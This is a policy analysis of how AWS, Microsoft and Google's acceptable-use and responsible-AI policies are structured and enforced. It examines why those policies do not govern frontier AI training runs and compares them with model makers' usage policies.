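# Cloud providers' acceptable-use policies and their limits as a lever over frontier AI developers

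## What is an acceptable-use policy, and where are frontier models trained?

An acceptable-use policy is the part of a service contract that lists what a customer may not do with the service. A customer that breaks the policy can lose access to the service. Web hosts and universities have these policies, and so do cloud providers, which rent out computing power. The biggest cloud providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Specialists such as CoreWeave compete with them, mostly by renting out the chips that AI needs.

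For most cloud customers, an acceptable-use policy is routine paperwork. It may matter more for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best known, rent much of the computing power they use. A provider that can withdraw that computing power might be able to set conditions on what they build with it. If so, a few cloud companies could do part of a regulator's job through policies they already have. Whether they could depends on how the contracts work and which developers rent their computing power.

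### The documents in a cloud contract

An acceptable-use policy is one of several documents that a customer accepts together, and its worth depends on the others. AWS is a good example because it publishes its full standard set. Its Customer Agreement binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" or starts using the services, and opening an account takes only an email address and a means of payment (AWS, 2026). The agreement covers fees, liability, suspension and termination. It also incorporates the acceptable-use policy, the service terms (rules for particular products), a privacy notice, the website terms and trademark guidelines.

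If two of these conflict, the service terms beat the Customer Agreement, and the Customer Agreement beats everything else, including the acceptable-use policy. Google has a similar order. In the Cloud Terms of Service of October 2025, Google (2025) puts its data-processing addendum first, then the customer's order form, then the main terms, and last a group of linked documents, the acceptable-use policy among them. (The change log that Google (2026) keeps for its cloud platform has only small amendments between then and June 2026, on matters such as billing and product names.)

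The acceptable-use policy's last place in the order of precedence matters only where documents conflict, and a ban on some use rarely conflicts with anything in the standard terms. It would matter if a large customer negotiated a conflicting promise into an order form. For example, if Google promised a developer a block of chips for training a particular model, and later restricted such training in its acceptable-use policy, the order form would take precedence.

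Cloud providers enforce their acceptable-use policies through their broader customer contracts. Under its Customer Agreement, AWS can suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer is in material breach, or that the customer's use poses a security risk to a third party or could expose AWS to liability. The customer still owes any fees incurred while suspended. Microsoft includes its acceptable-use policy in its Product Terms and promises to suspend service only as far as reasonably necessary, with reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately.

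Google's terms give a customer 24 hours to correct a violation of the acceptable-use policy before suspension. But another clause lets Google suspend immediately for breach of a list of restrictions, which includes a ban on using the services in violation of that same policy. Read literally, the terms don't require Google to give the 24 hours.

Under their standard terms, AWS and Google can each end a customer's cloud agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, even if the customer hasn't breached it. Both can also change their rules without the customer's agreement. Changes to AWS policies take effect when AWS posts them, and material changes to Google's linked documents normally take effect 30 days after posting. Microsoft's terms, by contrast, generally stay fixed from when a customer buys or renews a subscription until that subscription ends.

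The newest layer is the responsible-AI policy, which adds rules for a provider's AI services. The AWS Responsible AI Policy (AWS, 2025) supplements the company's acceptable-use policy and service terms. Microsoft's equivalent is the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. Both apply only to AI services that the provider itself supplies, which is an important limit.

These are the standard terms, and a frontier developer has probably signed a different contract. If a customer has signed an offline version of Google's terms, that version applies instead of the online terms for the same services. Google has a separate master agreement for the public sector, for example. AWS's Service Terms (2026) likewise refer to the Customer Agreement "or other agreement with us". The reported terms of the big AI deals also differ greatly from a click-through contract. According to a Reuters account of Anthropic's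 confidential prospectus, published by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), the company's commitment to Google runs to July 2033 and its commitment to Amazon to April 2036. Anthropic also leases equipment through Broadcom, a chip company, and neither side can cancel those leases except on default. It seems very unlikely that a customer would make such long commitments to a supplier that could end the contract on a month's notice.

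It is less clear whether such contracts keep the standard acceptable-use policy, since the reported terms concern money and dates. AWS appears to have written its Service Terms to accompany negotiated contracts as well as the standard one, and those terms treat a violation of the acceptable-use policy as grounds for removing content. AWS's negotiated contracts may therefore well keep the policy. A developer with enough bargaining power could still have had it softened, and outsiders could not easily tell.

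### What the customer rents

Which of these documents apply depends on what the customer buys. At one end of the range, the customer rents raw compute, such as virtual servers from Amazon EC2. The provider keeps the machines running, and the customer runs its own software on them and decides what they compute. The customer agreement, the service terms and the acceptable-use policy apply, and usually nothing more.

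A managed AI service is a ready-made tool, such as AWS HealthScribe, which drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. The customer supplies the recording and AWS supplies the model, so the AWS Responsible AI Policy also applies.

Cloud providers also host models made by other companies. A business can use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for access to models, without dealing with Anthropic directly. The AWS Responsible AI Policy covers third-party models that AWS provides, and the developer may add its own usage policy for anyone who uses the model. The AWS Customer Agreement allows separate terms for third-party content, and Microsoft leaves other publishers' products to those publishers' terms. The developer of a hosted model can therefore set conditions for the cloud provider's customers, which is the reverse of a provider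 using its policy to influence a developer.

A developer that trains a frontier model on rented machines mostly buys raw compute, meaning chips, power and fast connections between the chips. It brings its own code and data, so the training run falls outside the policies that providers wrote specifically for AI. The boundary is a little blurry because a developer that trained on SageMaker AI, AWS's managed toolkit for building models, would be using an AWS AI service. But the general pattern has the slightly perverse result that a clinic using a provider's AI service to summarise appointments comes under more AI-specific rules than a company training a frontier model.

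A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The developer then runs the finished model to answer requests, which engineers call inference. Both need similar machines, and Anthropic uses one pool for both. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) drew on the company's public prospectus, which describes computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27% went on serving paying customers. The outlet estimated that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

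Training and serving customers draw on the same pool of machines, which makes it harder for a provider to restrict training alone. If a provider took back a tenth of a developer's machines, the developer would choose what to cut. It could keep the training run going and serve fewer customers, or cut back training to keep serving them. This choice is limited because a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips and cannot simply spread across whatever machines are left.

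The standard terms also apply more easily to using a model than to training one. AWS defines an "End User" as anyone who uses the customer's content, which includes software, so a person who chats with a model that a developer runs on AWS is an end user. The developer is responsible for that person's conduct and must suspend their access on learning of a violation. During training, the model may have no outside users.

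### Who trains where

Ownership of the machines is a rough guide to where training happens. On that basis the main developers looked like this in late 2026:

| Developer | Where it trains | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly rented machines | Cloud providers and infrastructure partners, including Oracle |
| Anthropic | Rented machines, with a shift towards chips it leases directly | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, with leases through Broadcom |
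| Google | Its own machines | Google, which also rents capacity to Anthropic |
| Meta | Mainly its own machines | Meta, with some outside suppliers |
| SpaceXAI | Its own machines | SpaceX, which also rents capacity to Anthropic |

Anthropic's position is the best documented, because of the prospectus. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), relaying a report by Fortune, listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft as current suppliers. It also described a series of agreements made between May and October 2026 to use Nvidia chips owned by SpaceX. With one shared pool of computing capacity, any of these suppliers might host part of a training run.

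OpenAI is harder to classify. Its largest project is Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan, and it expects to share the costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, according to CNA. Sharing the cost of a data centre differs from renting servers by the hour, even if someone else owns the building. Meta has committed $600 billion to data centres over three years, as the Greek outlet Liberal.gr reported in *Anthropic*, and works with Fluidstack, a smaller cloud provider.

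An acceptable-use policy is a customer's promise to a provider, so it can constrain at most the part of the industry that trains models on other companies' machines. Google and SpaceXAI train on their own machines and have made no such promise. Google can enforce its cloud terms against Anthropic, for example, but is not bound by any outside provider's terms when it trains Gemini. The same is true of Meta to the extent that it uses its own data centres.

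That part may be shrinking. CNA reported that Anthropic is moving from a cloud-only model towards dedicated data centres and directly leased chips. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide the land and power and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Anthropic will still depend on other companies' property, but a lease of equipment or a building is a different kind of contract from a cloud account, and there is no particular reason to expect it to include a cloud provider's acceptable-use policy.

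### What the idea needs

To set conditions on training, a cloud provider that rents compute to a developer needs a rule that covers the training run, a way to detect breaches, the ability to act on them, and a customer with no other source of compute. If any of these is missing, the developer can carry on much as before.

AWS and Google can drop a standard customer for any reason, but that power gives them less influence over a developer than a rule with stated conditions would. A developer that knows only that its provider might end the contract does not know what to do differently, such as which tests to run before training or at what point to stop. To steer the developer, the provider has to tell it what would trigger the cut-off, and the developer has to believe it.

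Cloud providers find it hard to detect breaches of their acceptable-use policies because they also promise customers privacy. AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content except to provide the services or comply with the law. It can ask a customer for information to verify compliance, and Google reserves the right to review a customer's data and applications when it investigates a possible violation. These rights are most useful to a provider that already suspects a breach.

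To act against a developer, a cloud provider needs both a contractual right and the willingness to use it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Suspending the developer would hurt such a provider's investment and sales. It might also help the provider as a rival, which would make even a well-founded suspension look suspect.

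On the last condition, the evidence from Anthropic is mixed. The company has built software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier, and this weakens each provider's leverage. But Anthropic also says it doesn't have enough computing power to meet customer demand, and it warns investors that its business could suffer if a supplier curtailed, repriced or ended its access. Having several suppliers makes it easier for a developer to survive the loss of one, but it may still struggle to replace the lost machines quickly while other companies are trying to buy them too.

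## What do the cloud providers' policies prohibit?

AWS, Microsoft and Google each have a general acceptable-use policy and extra rules for AI services. The general policies mostly deal with crime, abuse and damage to the provider's systems. The AI rules cover more uses, including surveillance, weapons and automated decisions about people. Neither the general policies nor the AI rules limit how powerful a model a customer may train or require specific safety steps before training.

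### The general policies

AWS has the shortest acceptable-use policy of the three, with six prohibitions (AWS, 2021). Customers may not use AWS for illegal or fraudulent activity, to violate the rights of others, to violate the security of any computer or network, or to send spam. They also may not use it for anything that promotes child sexual exploitation, or to threaten, incite, promote or actively encourage violence, terrorism or "other serious harm". They may not let anyone else do these things either. AWS last updated the policy on 1 July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text doesn't mention AI.

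The rule on "other serious harm" applies to a customer that threatens or encourages harm. A company that builds a dangerous AI model usually does neither, so the rule usually wouldn't cover it, even though the phrase sounds broad enough to.

When judging a suspected violation, AWS may consider the customer's ability and willingness to comply with the policy, including its processes for preventing, finding and removing prohibited content. This matters most for customers with many users of their own. If somebody posts illegal material on a forum that runs on AWS, AWS can treat the forum more leniently if it has working moderation than if it ignores complaints. AWS could similarly ask how an AI developer stops criminals from misusing its chatbot, but it would be checking the developer's processes against its six prohibitions, which include no standard for AI safety.

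As of October 2026, the acceptable-use clause in Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the part of its Product Terms that covers cloud products, listed twelve prohibitions. Several match the AWS list, such as illegal use, violating others' rights, breaking into systems and sending spam. Others protect Microsoft itself. Customers may not replicate a product's functionality, scrape data from a service, get round the limits on its programming interfaces, or extract the weights of its AI models. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.)

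In February 2025, the same clause in Microsoft's *For Online Services* had only eight items, none of which banned replicating products, scraping, extracting weights or bypassing interface limits. Microsoft has since revised its general policy as AI advanced quickly, but the new prohibitions mainly protect its own products and models.

Microsoft's 2026 wording also bans cryptocurrency mining outright, whereas the 2025 wording allowed it with Microsoft's written approval. Mining is legal in many countries, and unlike the bans on fraud or hacking, this rule excludes a type of computation regardless of the customer's purpose. Microsoft similarly prohibits "sustained distributed computing" on Dev Box, its cloud workstation for programmers. A provider can evidently restrict what its machines compute, but none of these three companies has written a rule about training powerful AI models.

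Microsoft's terms also restrict "High-Risk Use", meaning any use in which a failure of its service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. An example would be software that controls hospital equipment and stops working during an outage. The customer has to design the application so that people stay reasonably safe if the service fails, and has to cover Microsoft's losses from any claims. Despite its name, the rule doesn't cover harm from software that works as its owner intended.

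Google Cloud's undated acceptable-use policy has nine prohibitions for all customers. They cover illegal activity, violating others' legal rights, fraud, malware, spam, and interference with Google's services. Google gives terrorism, child abuse and violence that can cause death as examples of illegal activity. Its rule on unauthorised access protects only Google's own services, so the policy prohibits an attack on somebody else's network only if the attack counts as illegal activity or distributing malware.

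Google also has rules for particular products, and one of these is the policy's only rule on weapons. Customers of Google Maps Platform, which supplies maps to other companies' apps, may not assist in the use of weapons where that use would be, or would likely be, unlawful. The rule applies to a delivery app that shows a Google map but not to a company that rents thousands of Google's chips. This makes little practical difference, since the general ban on illegal activity would cover most unlawful uses of weapons. But it suggests that Google wrote these rules product by product, as problems came up, rather than by ranking which customers could do the most damage.

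All three companies ban illegal use, and this is the part of their general policies that could change most without being redrafted. Microsoft's version covers anything "prohibited by law, regulation, governmental order or decree". If a country made it a crime to train a very large model without a licence, a customer that did so there would breach all three policies from the day the law took effect. Until a law restricts training, though, the ban on illegal use doesn't restrict it either.

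### The extra rules for AI services

The AI policies are newer and more specific. AWS's Responsible AI Policy of January 2025 has seven prohibitions. Customers may not use its AI services for intentional disinformation, to track or identify people unlawfully, to imitate a person's voice or likeness without consent, to harm children, or to harass people or encourage harm to them. They also may not deliberately bypass a model's safety filters, or use the services to perform a lethal function in a weapon "without human authorization or control". The weapons rule therefore allows an AI system to help operate a weapon as long as a human authorises or controls the lethal function.

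AWS also has a rule for consequential decisions, meaning those that affect someone's rights, health or safety. Its examples include medical diagnosis, court proceedings, hiring, lending, and access to housing or education. A customer that uses AWS's AI for such decisions must evaluate the risks and put in place appropriate human oversight, testing and other safeguards. AWS doesn't define "appropriate", so a hospital and a bank could reasonably do quite different things. But customers agree to tell AWS, if asked, what they intend to use the AI services for and whether they comply with the policy.

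Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct is much longer. In version 2.0, dated 1 April 2025, Microsoft lists eight duties and twenty-one restrictions, followed by detailed rules on content. The company had merged three earlier codes, for generative AI, facial recognition and synthetic speech, and it designed the new one to fit better with laws such as the EU AI Act. This probably explains why so many of the restrictions concern surveillance and profiling. Customers may not use Microsoft's AI services to:

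- score people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment
- predict who will commit crimes solely from profiles or personality traits
- infer people's emotions from their faces, movements or speech
- build facial-recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or security cameras
- recognise faces for state or local police in the United States.

In the product terms for Azure, its cloud platform, Microsoft repeats the ban on facial recognition for American police and warns that a violation may lead to immediate suspension.

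The code is also the strictest of the three on human oversight. Customers must test every application they build with Microsoft's AI services thoroughly and continuously, and provide appropriate human oversight, controls against misuse, and a way for users to report problems. If a system acts with little or no human involvement, they must give people the means to monitor it and intervene, especially before sensitive or hard-to-reverse actions. They must also document what the system can do by itself and its limits. These are sensible duties for AI agents, and a careful frontier developer would probably want something similar, but they don't apply to a developer that trains its own model on raw compute.

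Microsoft's code prohibits customers from using the company's AI services in any way that can inflict harm on "individuals, organizations, or society". Taken literally, this would rule out many ordinary business uses, including a marketing campaign that took customers from a rival. In practice, it lets Microsoft act against harms that the code's other rules don't cover. For example, the code has rules on terrorism, violent threats, malware and romantic chatbots, but none specifically about weapons.

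Microsoft can limit access to an AI service when it has a reasonable basis to believe that a customer has broken the code or the acceptable-use policy. It may also use automated classifiers to scan for signs of a violation. Under the code, Microsoft has sole discretion over whether a customer loses access. Customers must follow the most current version of the code, so unlike most of Microsoft's terms, it can become stricter during a subscription. Versions later than April 2025 may differ from this description.

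According to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, Microsoft extended the code in June 2026 to every model that customers deploy through Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The code had previously applied only to Microsoft's own AI services and to a group of outside models that Microsoft sells directly. It now covers the small open models in Foundry's catalogue as well as OpenAI's models, but it still applies only on Microsoft's AI platform.

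Microsoft also controls the safety filters on the models it sells. Customers can adjust how strict the filters are, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn them partly or fully off, and only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can ask. The same applies to changes in abuse monitoring, Microsoft's own check for misuse, and the criteria for turning it off may be stricter for some advanced models. So Microsoft is willing in principle to impose tougher conditions for more advanced models, at least on the companies that use them.

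Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers illegal and dangerous activity, attacks on security, sexual and violent content, and deception. It bans tracking people without their consent. In high-risk fields such as employment, healthcare and finance, it also bans automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights if no human supervises them. Like AWS and Microsoft, Google prohibits users from manipulating a model to bypass its safety filters.

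Google's policy differs from the other two in its scope and its exceptions. It applies to the Google products that refer to it, so it binds a cloud customer only if the terms for their product include it. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harms. A novelist who wants a violent scene and a researcher who studies extremist propaganda might both qualify. Google decides when to grant an exception, and the policy gives no procedure for requesting one.

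### How the policies compare

The table combines the general cloud policies of AWS, Microsoft and Google with their AI policies. "All" marks a rule that applies to every cloud customer, and "AI" marks a rule that applies only to customers of the AI services that the AI policy covers.

| Subject | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal use | All: banned | All: banned | All: banned |
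| Attacks on computer systems | All: no violating the security of any system | All: no unauthorised access, disruption or malware | All: no malware, and no attacks on Google's services |
| Deception | All: no fraud. AI: no intentional disinformation or unauthorised impersonation | AI: no deception or impersonation without consent; customers must disclose AI output | All: no fraud or phishing. AI: no deceptive impersonation or misleading political and health claims |
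| Surveillance and biometrics | AI: no unlawful tracking, monitoring or identification | AI: long list, including emotion recognition and scraped face databases | AI: no tracking without consent, and no biometrics without legally required consent |
| Weapons | AI: no lethal function without human authorisation or control | No specific rule | Maps customers only: no help with unlawful use |
| Consequential decisions | AI: customer must assess risks and add safeguards | AI: banned without appropriate human oversight | AI: harmful automated decisions banned without human supervision in high-risk fields |
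| Duty of human oversight | AI: for consequential decisions | AI: for all applications, with more for autonomous systems | AI: for harmful decisions in high-risk fields |
| Penalties | Removal of content or resources; suspension under the main contract | Suspension, or loss of access to AI services | Suspension or termination under the general policy |

Almost all the prohibitions in the middle of the table apply only to AI services. For example, Microsoft's code of conduct bars a company from using Microsoft's AI services to guess job applicants' emotions from video interviews. But the company could run its own emotion-recognition model on ordinary Azure servers, where only the general policy applies. Whether that was allowed would depend on whether emotion recognition was legal where the company worked and whether it violated the applicants' rights.

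The penalties are fairly similar across the policies. None sets a fine; instead, the provider removes content or cuts off a particular service or the whole account. This may be enough for a small customer, which can lose its website overnight. The policies also don't specify which penalty follows which breach, so a customer can't tell in advance whether a violation would bring a warning, a partial restriction or a full suspension.

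### The rules that model makers add

Model makers also have their own usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, expressly including customers who use Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Anthropic also requires customers who use Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, to comply with the cloud provider's policies.

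Where the two sets of rules differ, the customer has to follow the stricter one. Suppose a defence company wants to use Claude on Bedrock to write targeting software for a missile that a human operator must authorise before it fires. The AWS weapons rule would allow this, because a human controls the decision to fire. But Anthropic bans the development of weapons, including software for targeting and fire control, with or without a human operator, so the company would have to use a different model. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, so a defence ministry might get permission that the company couldn't.

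Anthropic's policy is stricter than the cloud providers' on several other subjects. It prohibits using Claude to decide or suggest whom to investigate, arrest or sentence. When Claude helps give an individual medical, legal or financial advice, or helps decide matters such as credit and housing, a qualified person must normally review its recommendation and have the authority to change it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. If Claude controls machinery that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. AWS asks only for "appropriate" human oversight of consequential decisions, which leaves much more to the customer.

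A contract normally gives rights only to the companies that signed it, so a model maker might have no direct claim against a Microsoft customer that breaks the model maker's rules. Microsoft addresses this in its terms for some hosted models. It names xAI, the maker of the Grok models, as an "intended third-party beneficiary", which lets xAI enforce its own acceptable-use policy against Microsoft's customers. Meta and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, have the same right for the terms they add. The French company Mistral also adds terms, but Microsoft doesn't give it an express right to enforce them.

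The added terms mix public safety with the model makers' commercial interests. For the Llama models that Microsoft sells, Meta prohibits uses that risk death or bodily harm, including military, nuclear and espionage uses. It also requires customers to advertise Meta by displaying the words "Built with Llama". Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use the models, a rule that mostly affects Meta's largest competitors. Microsoft passes all three rules on to its customers in the same list.

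Black Forest Labs extends its rules further, to its customers' users. A customer that builds its models into an app must bind the app's users to terms that protect Black Forest Labs at least as much as the terms the customer accepted. If Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects that a user has broken those terms, the customer must cut the user off immediately. A model maker can therefore force the removal of someone who has no contract with it or with Microsoft. The three cloud providers' general policies give them no such specific power over their customers' users, although AWS's main contract has a broader rule on end users.

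These terms can also change quietly. In January 2026 Microsoft put the detailed conditions for Grok, Llama, Black Forest Labs and Mistral models into its Product Terms, where a monthly change log listed any amendment. In June it moved them to a separate documentation page. SAMexpert points out that Microsoft can now change them at any time without formal notice, and advises customers to keep checking the page. Third-party models in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning catalogue have their own licences, so a careful customer may have to read the general policy, the code of conduct and a separate licence before using a single model.

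Some model makers also want to watch for violations themselves. A forum post by TomAnthony, *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, quotes an AWS announcement about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models. According to the quoted announcement, Anthropic requires AWS customers who use these models, or future ones of similar or greater capability, to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. The data leaves AWS's security boundary, and Anthropic searches it for patterns of misuse that a single exchange wouldn't reveal. If the quotation is accurate, Anthropic can see some AWS customers' activity that AWS doesn't normally share with outsiders. It also bases this requirement on a model's capability, which the cloud providers' general policies never do.

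### What none of the policies contains

None of the six cloud policies in the table contains any of four kinds of rule that often come up in debates about frontier AI safety: compute thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks and pauses. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't contain them either. Some existing clauses are similar enough to be mistaken for such rules.

The policies set no compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation, usually measured in FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations), above which a rule applies. A customer that has paid for enough machines can therefore train a model of any size without facing further requirements under the acceptable-use policy. Microsoft does temporarily slow down customers who exceed the limits in its documentation, and it may do the same for excessive use of its generative AI services, but it presents these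 as capacity limits.

AWS requires testing when a customer uses AI for consequential decisions, and Microsoft requires it for every application built with its AI services. Both requirements are about whether an application behaves properly in its intended role, rather than whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A hospital might test whether a diagnostic tool misses cancers in older patients, for example. Microsoft does expect customers to look for "undesirable behaviors", and a thorough customer could include tests for dangerous capabilities. But Microsoft's code names no such capabilities and sets no result that a model must achieve.

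No provider requires customers to have, publish or follow a safety framework, a document in which a frontier developer says what safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. The closest clause is in AWS's general policy, which lets AWS consider a customer's policies and processes when it judges a suspected violation. AWS could look at a developer's safety framework under that clause if the framework dealt with fraud or hacking.

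The policies let providers suspend customers after a suspected violation, but they don't say when a customer should voluntarily pause the training or release of a model. A few clauses require that someone be able to stop a system that is already running. Microsoft requires human controls over autonomous AI systems, and Anthropic requires a person who can halt dangerous machinery. Switching off a faulty robot arm is quite different from stopping a training run because early tests look alarming.

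The policies' and terms' restrictions on training models mostly protect existing AI companies from imitation. Microsoft generally forbids customers to use its generative AI services to produce training data for models that do much the same job as a Microsoft AI service. Anthropic forbids anyone to train a model on Claude's outputs without permission, and Microsoft passes on a similar ban from Black Forest Labs. Anthropic's ban depends on where the training data came from, not on what the new model can do, so a startup that trained even a small, harmless customer-service model on Claude's answers without permission could lose its access to Claude.

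## Why do the policies not govern training runs?

Frontier training falls outside the providers' rules mainly because of their scope. The AI policies cover only certain services, and a developer that rents raw compute isn't using any of them. The general policies do cover the rented machines, but they prohibit crimes, attacks and abuses, and training a powerful model isn't normally any of these.

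### Where the AI rules stop

The AWS Responsible AI Policy applies to the AI and machine-learning services "that we provide". The AWS Service Terms set separate restrictions for a narrower category, "AI Services". The May 2026 version lists more than thirty products in this category, including Bedrock and Nova Forge, a service for building custom versions of Amazon's Nova models. It does not list EC2, where customers rent servers. It lists only one part of the SageMaker AI toolkit, the agent for customising models, although the Responsible AI Policy probably covers the rest as well.

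The duties in Microsoft's code of conduct apply to applications "built with Microsoft AI Services", and ordinary Azure servers are not among those services.

Google also keeps its AI restrictions separate from its general acceptable-use policy. In June 2023, it added a section called "Use Restrictions for AI/ML Services" to its product terms. Its change log lists three changes to the general policy between February 2023 and June 2026, none of which concerned training. One concerned terrorism and child exploitation, and the other two extended the policy to Google's office software and Google Maps Platform.

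AWS's Responsible AI Policy can apply to only part of a developer's work on a model. Suppose a developer trains a speech model on EC2 and prepares the training text by running recordings through Amazon Transcribe, which AWS lists as an AI service. The policy covers the transcription but not the training run.

### Testing the clauses on 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 AI chips for 90 days to train a general-purpose model. It suspects that the model may help people design weapons, but won't know until it tests the model. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, the run totals about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The general policies contain no compute threshold, so the run could breach them only through its purpose or its effects.

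| Clause | Does it apply to the rented chips? | Would the run breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal use (all three providers) | Yes | Only if the law forbids the training or the developer's purpose |
| Violating the rights of others (all three) | Yes | Possibly, because of the training data |
| Encouraging violence or "other serious harm" (AWS) | Yes | No, unless the developer encourages violence |
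| Attacks on computer systems (all three, in different forms) | Yes | No, unless the model attacks a system during training |
| High-Risk Use (Microsoft) | Yes | No, because the clause concerns failures of Microsoft's service |
| Lethal function without human control (AWS) | No, AI services only | No, because designing a weapon isn't operating one |
| Use that can "inflict harm" (Microsoft) | No, AI services only | Probably, if the clause applied |
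| Unlawful use of weapons (Google) | No, Maps customers only | No, unless the developer assists unlawful use |

Whether a training run breaches the ban on illegal use depends on the customer rather than the computation. If a company building a general chatbot, a contractor designing weapons under a lawful government contract, and an extremist group seeking a biological weapon all ran identical code on identical chips, a provider that looked only at the computation couldn't tell them apart. Yet only the extremist group would clearly breach the policies, because developing a biological weapon is a crime in most countries.

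A developer's training data could put it in breach of these policies, while its model's usefulness for weapons wouldn't matter. All three general policies protect other people's rights, and training on books copied without permission might infringe copyright, depending on the country and the facts.

EC2 has one weapons rule, which applies only to customers who run Microsoft's software on it. They may not use that software in an application that controls weapons, aircraft, or nuclear or chemical facilities, among other things. AWS passes this condition on from Microsoft, which can enforce it directly. The developer in the example could avoid the rule by training without Microsoft's software. Even if it used that software, the rule would not cover designing a weapon, only controlling one.

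Microsoft's ban on uses that can inflict harm on "individuals, organizations, or society" comes closest to covering the example, but it is part of the code of conduct, which doesn't apply to rented chips. If it did apply, the word "can" means Microsoft would only need to show that the use could cause harm, not that anybody had designed a weapon or that the developer wanted them to. A model that may help with weapons arguably meets that standard before anybody has used it.

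AWS also has a procedure for removing customers' content, and a trained model stored on its servers would presumably count as content. Under the August 2025 version of its terms, AWS normally gives a customer two business days to take down content that it reasonably believes is illegal or breaches the acceptable-use policy, but it can act without prior notice if the content is illegal. If a country outlawed possession of a certain kind of model, AWS could use this procedure to remove the finished model. Without such a law, the model's abilities alone wouldn't trigger the procedure.

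### Training through a managed AI service

A provider's policies can govern training when the developer does it through one of the provider's AI services. Microsoft Foundry, for example, lets customers fine-tune hosted models, which means training an existing model further on their own data. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model on technical papers about explosives so that it can help design bombs. Microsoft's code of conduct applies to this use of the service, and it prohibits "processing" content, as well as generating it, in ways that can inflict harm. Microsoft could therefore object to the fine-tuning itself, before anyone uses the finished model.

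An exception in Microsoft's code supports this reading. It lets customers use otherwise prohibited content to train and improve their own safety systems, or to fine-tune models that stop people from producing such content. For example, a company could train a filter on violent threats to block them. Microsoft would hardly need this exception if the code didn't cover training.

Bedrock's rules are looser. AWS bans the use of its AI services to harm people or encourage harm to them, but it has no rule against training a model on dangerous technical knowledge. Customers have exclusive use of the models they customise on Bedrock, and AWS promises not to access those models except to maintain or provide the service or to comply with the law. AWS can still ask a customer what its model is for.

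These services are mainly tools for adapting an existing model, so they probably matter little for frontier developers. Microsoft's harm clause can therefore cover an afternoon's fine-tuning job but not the 90-day training run.

### Could a use policy regulate a type of computation?

An acceptable-use policy could regulate training, because it can restrict which calculations a computer performs as well as what people do with it. Microsoft and AWS, for example, both ban cryptocurrency mining, which involves running computers at full power to earn digital coins. AWS's ban covers all its services, including raw compute, and customers may not let their own users mine either. As recently as August 2025, AWS allowed mining with its prior written approval.

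Microsoft's original rule, which had the same exception, took effect on 1 December 2022, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft slaps cryptomining ban on Azure users* (2022). The company presented it as part of an effort to improve security and reduce fraud. Neowin's *Microsoft bans crypto mining on its online services* reported that Microsoft also said mining could disrupt its network and affect other customers.

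Because the mining rule exempted approved customers, it was effectively a licensing system for one kind of computation. A provider could apply the same rule to training runs above a certain size, and ask to see a developer's safety plans before approving a run.

The 2022 rule also suggests that a training clause might take effect slowly. The rule applied to new licences immediately but to existing ones only on renewal. BetaNews noted that a customer could therefore hold several licences under different policies. A developer with a ten-year contract might not face a new clause for years, unless the contract let the provider change the rules sooner.

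Mining is a weaker comparison when it comes to providers' motives. Miners caused trouble for the provider and its other customers, whereas providers are eager to sell frontier training, and its feared harms would mostly fall on outsiders. This difference in incentives might explain why providers restricted mining and not training, but it doesn't change what a contract can do.

Providers do sometimes restrict a lawful use because of its effects on outsiders. Amazon has a moratorium on police use of face comparison in criminal investigations through Rekognition, AWS's image-analysis service, with an exception for finding missing people. But Amazon gave up only some possible customers for one product, far less than it would give up by turning away a frontier developer.

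Google Cloud's *Service Terms* allow a customer to host its telecommunications business on Google's services if it has all the licences that regulators require. The customer may not use the services to provide the connection itself, such as a virtual private network. A training clause could similarly require a developer to hold any licence or safety certificate the law demanded, although this would add little where no such law existed.

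Sinnet, which supplies AWS services in the Beijing region, has a clause on AI in its general cloud contract. Customers who use any of its services to provide generative AI in China must complete the security assessments and filings that the law requires. The clause therefore applies to a company that runs its own chatbot on rented servers. It doesn't govern training, because the duty arises when a customer provides AI to others.

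### Bans on building competing models

Most clauses against competing models restrict where the training data comes from rather than the training run itself. AWS doesn't let customers use its listed AI services to generate content "for the express purpose of training an AI model or service", except where the service permits it. Read literally, this clause could apply to the developer that used Amazon Transcribe to prepare training text for its speech model. If the developer paid people to type out the same recordings, it could train the same model on the same EC2 chips without breaking the rule.

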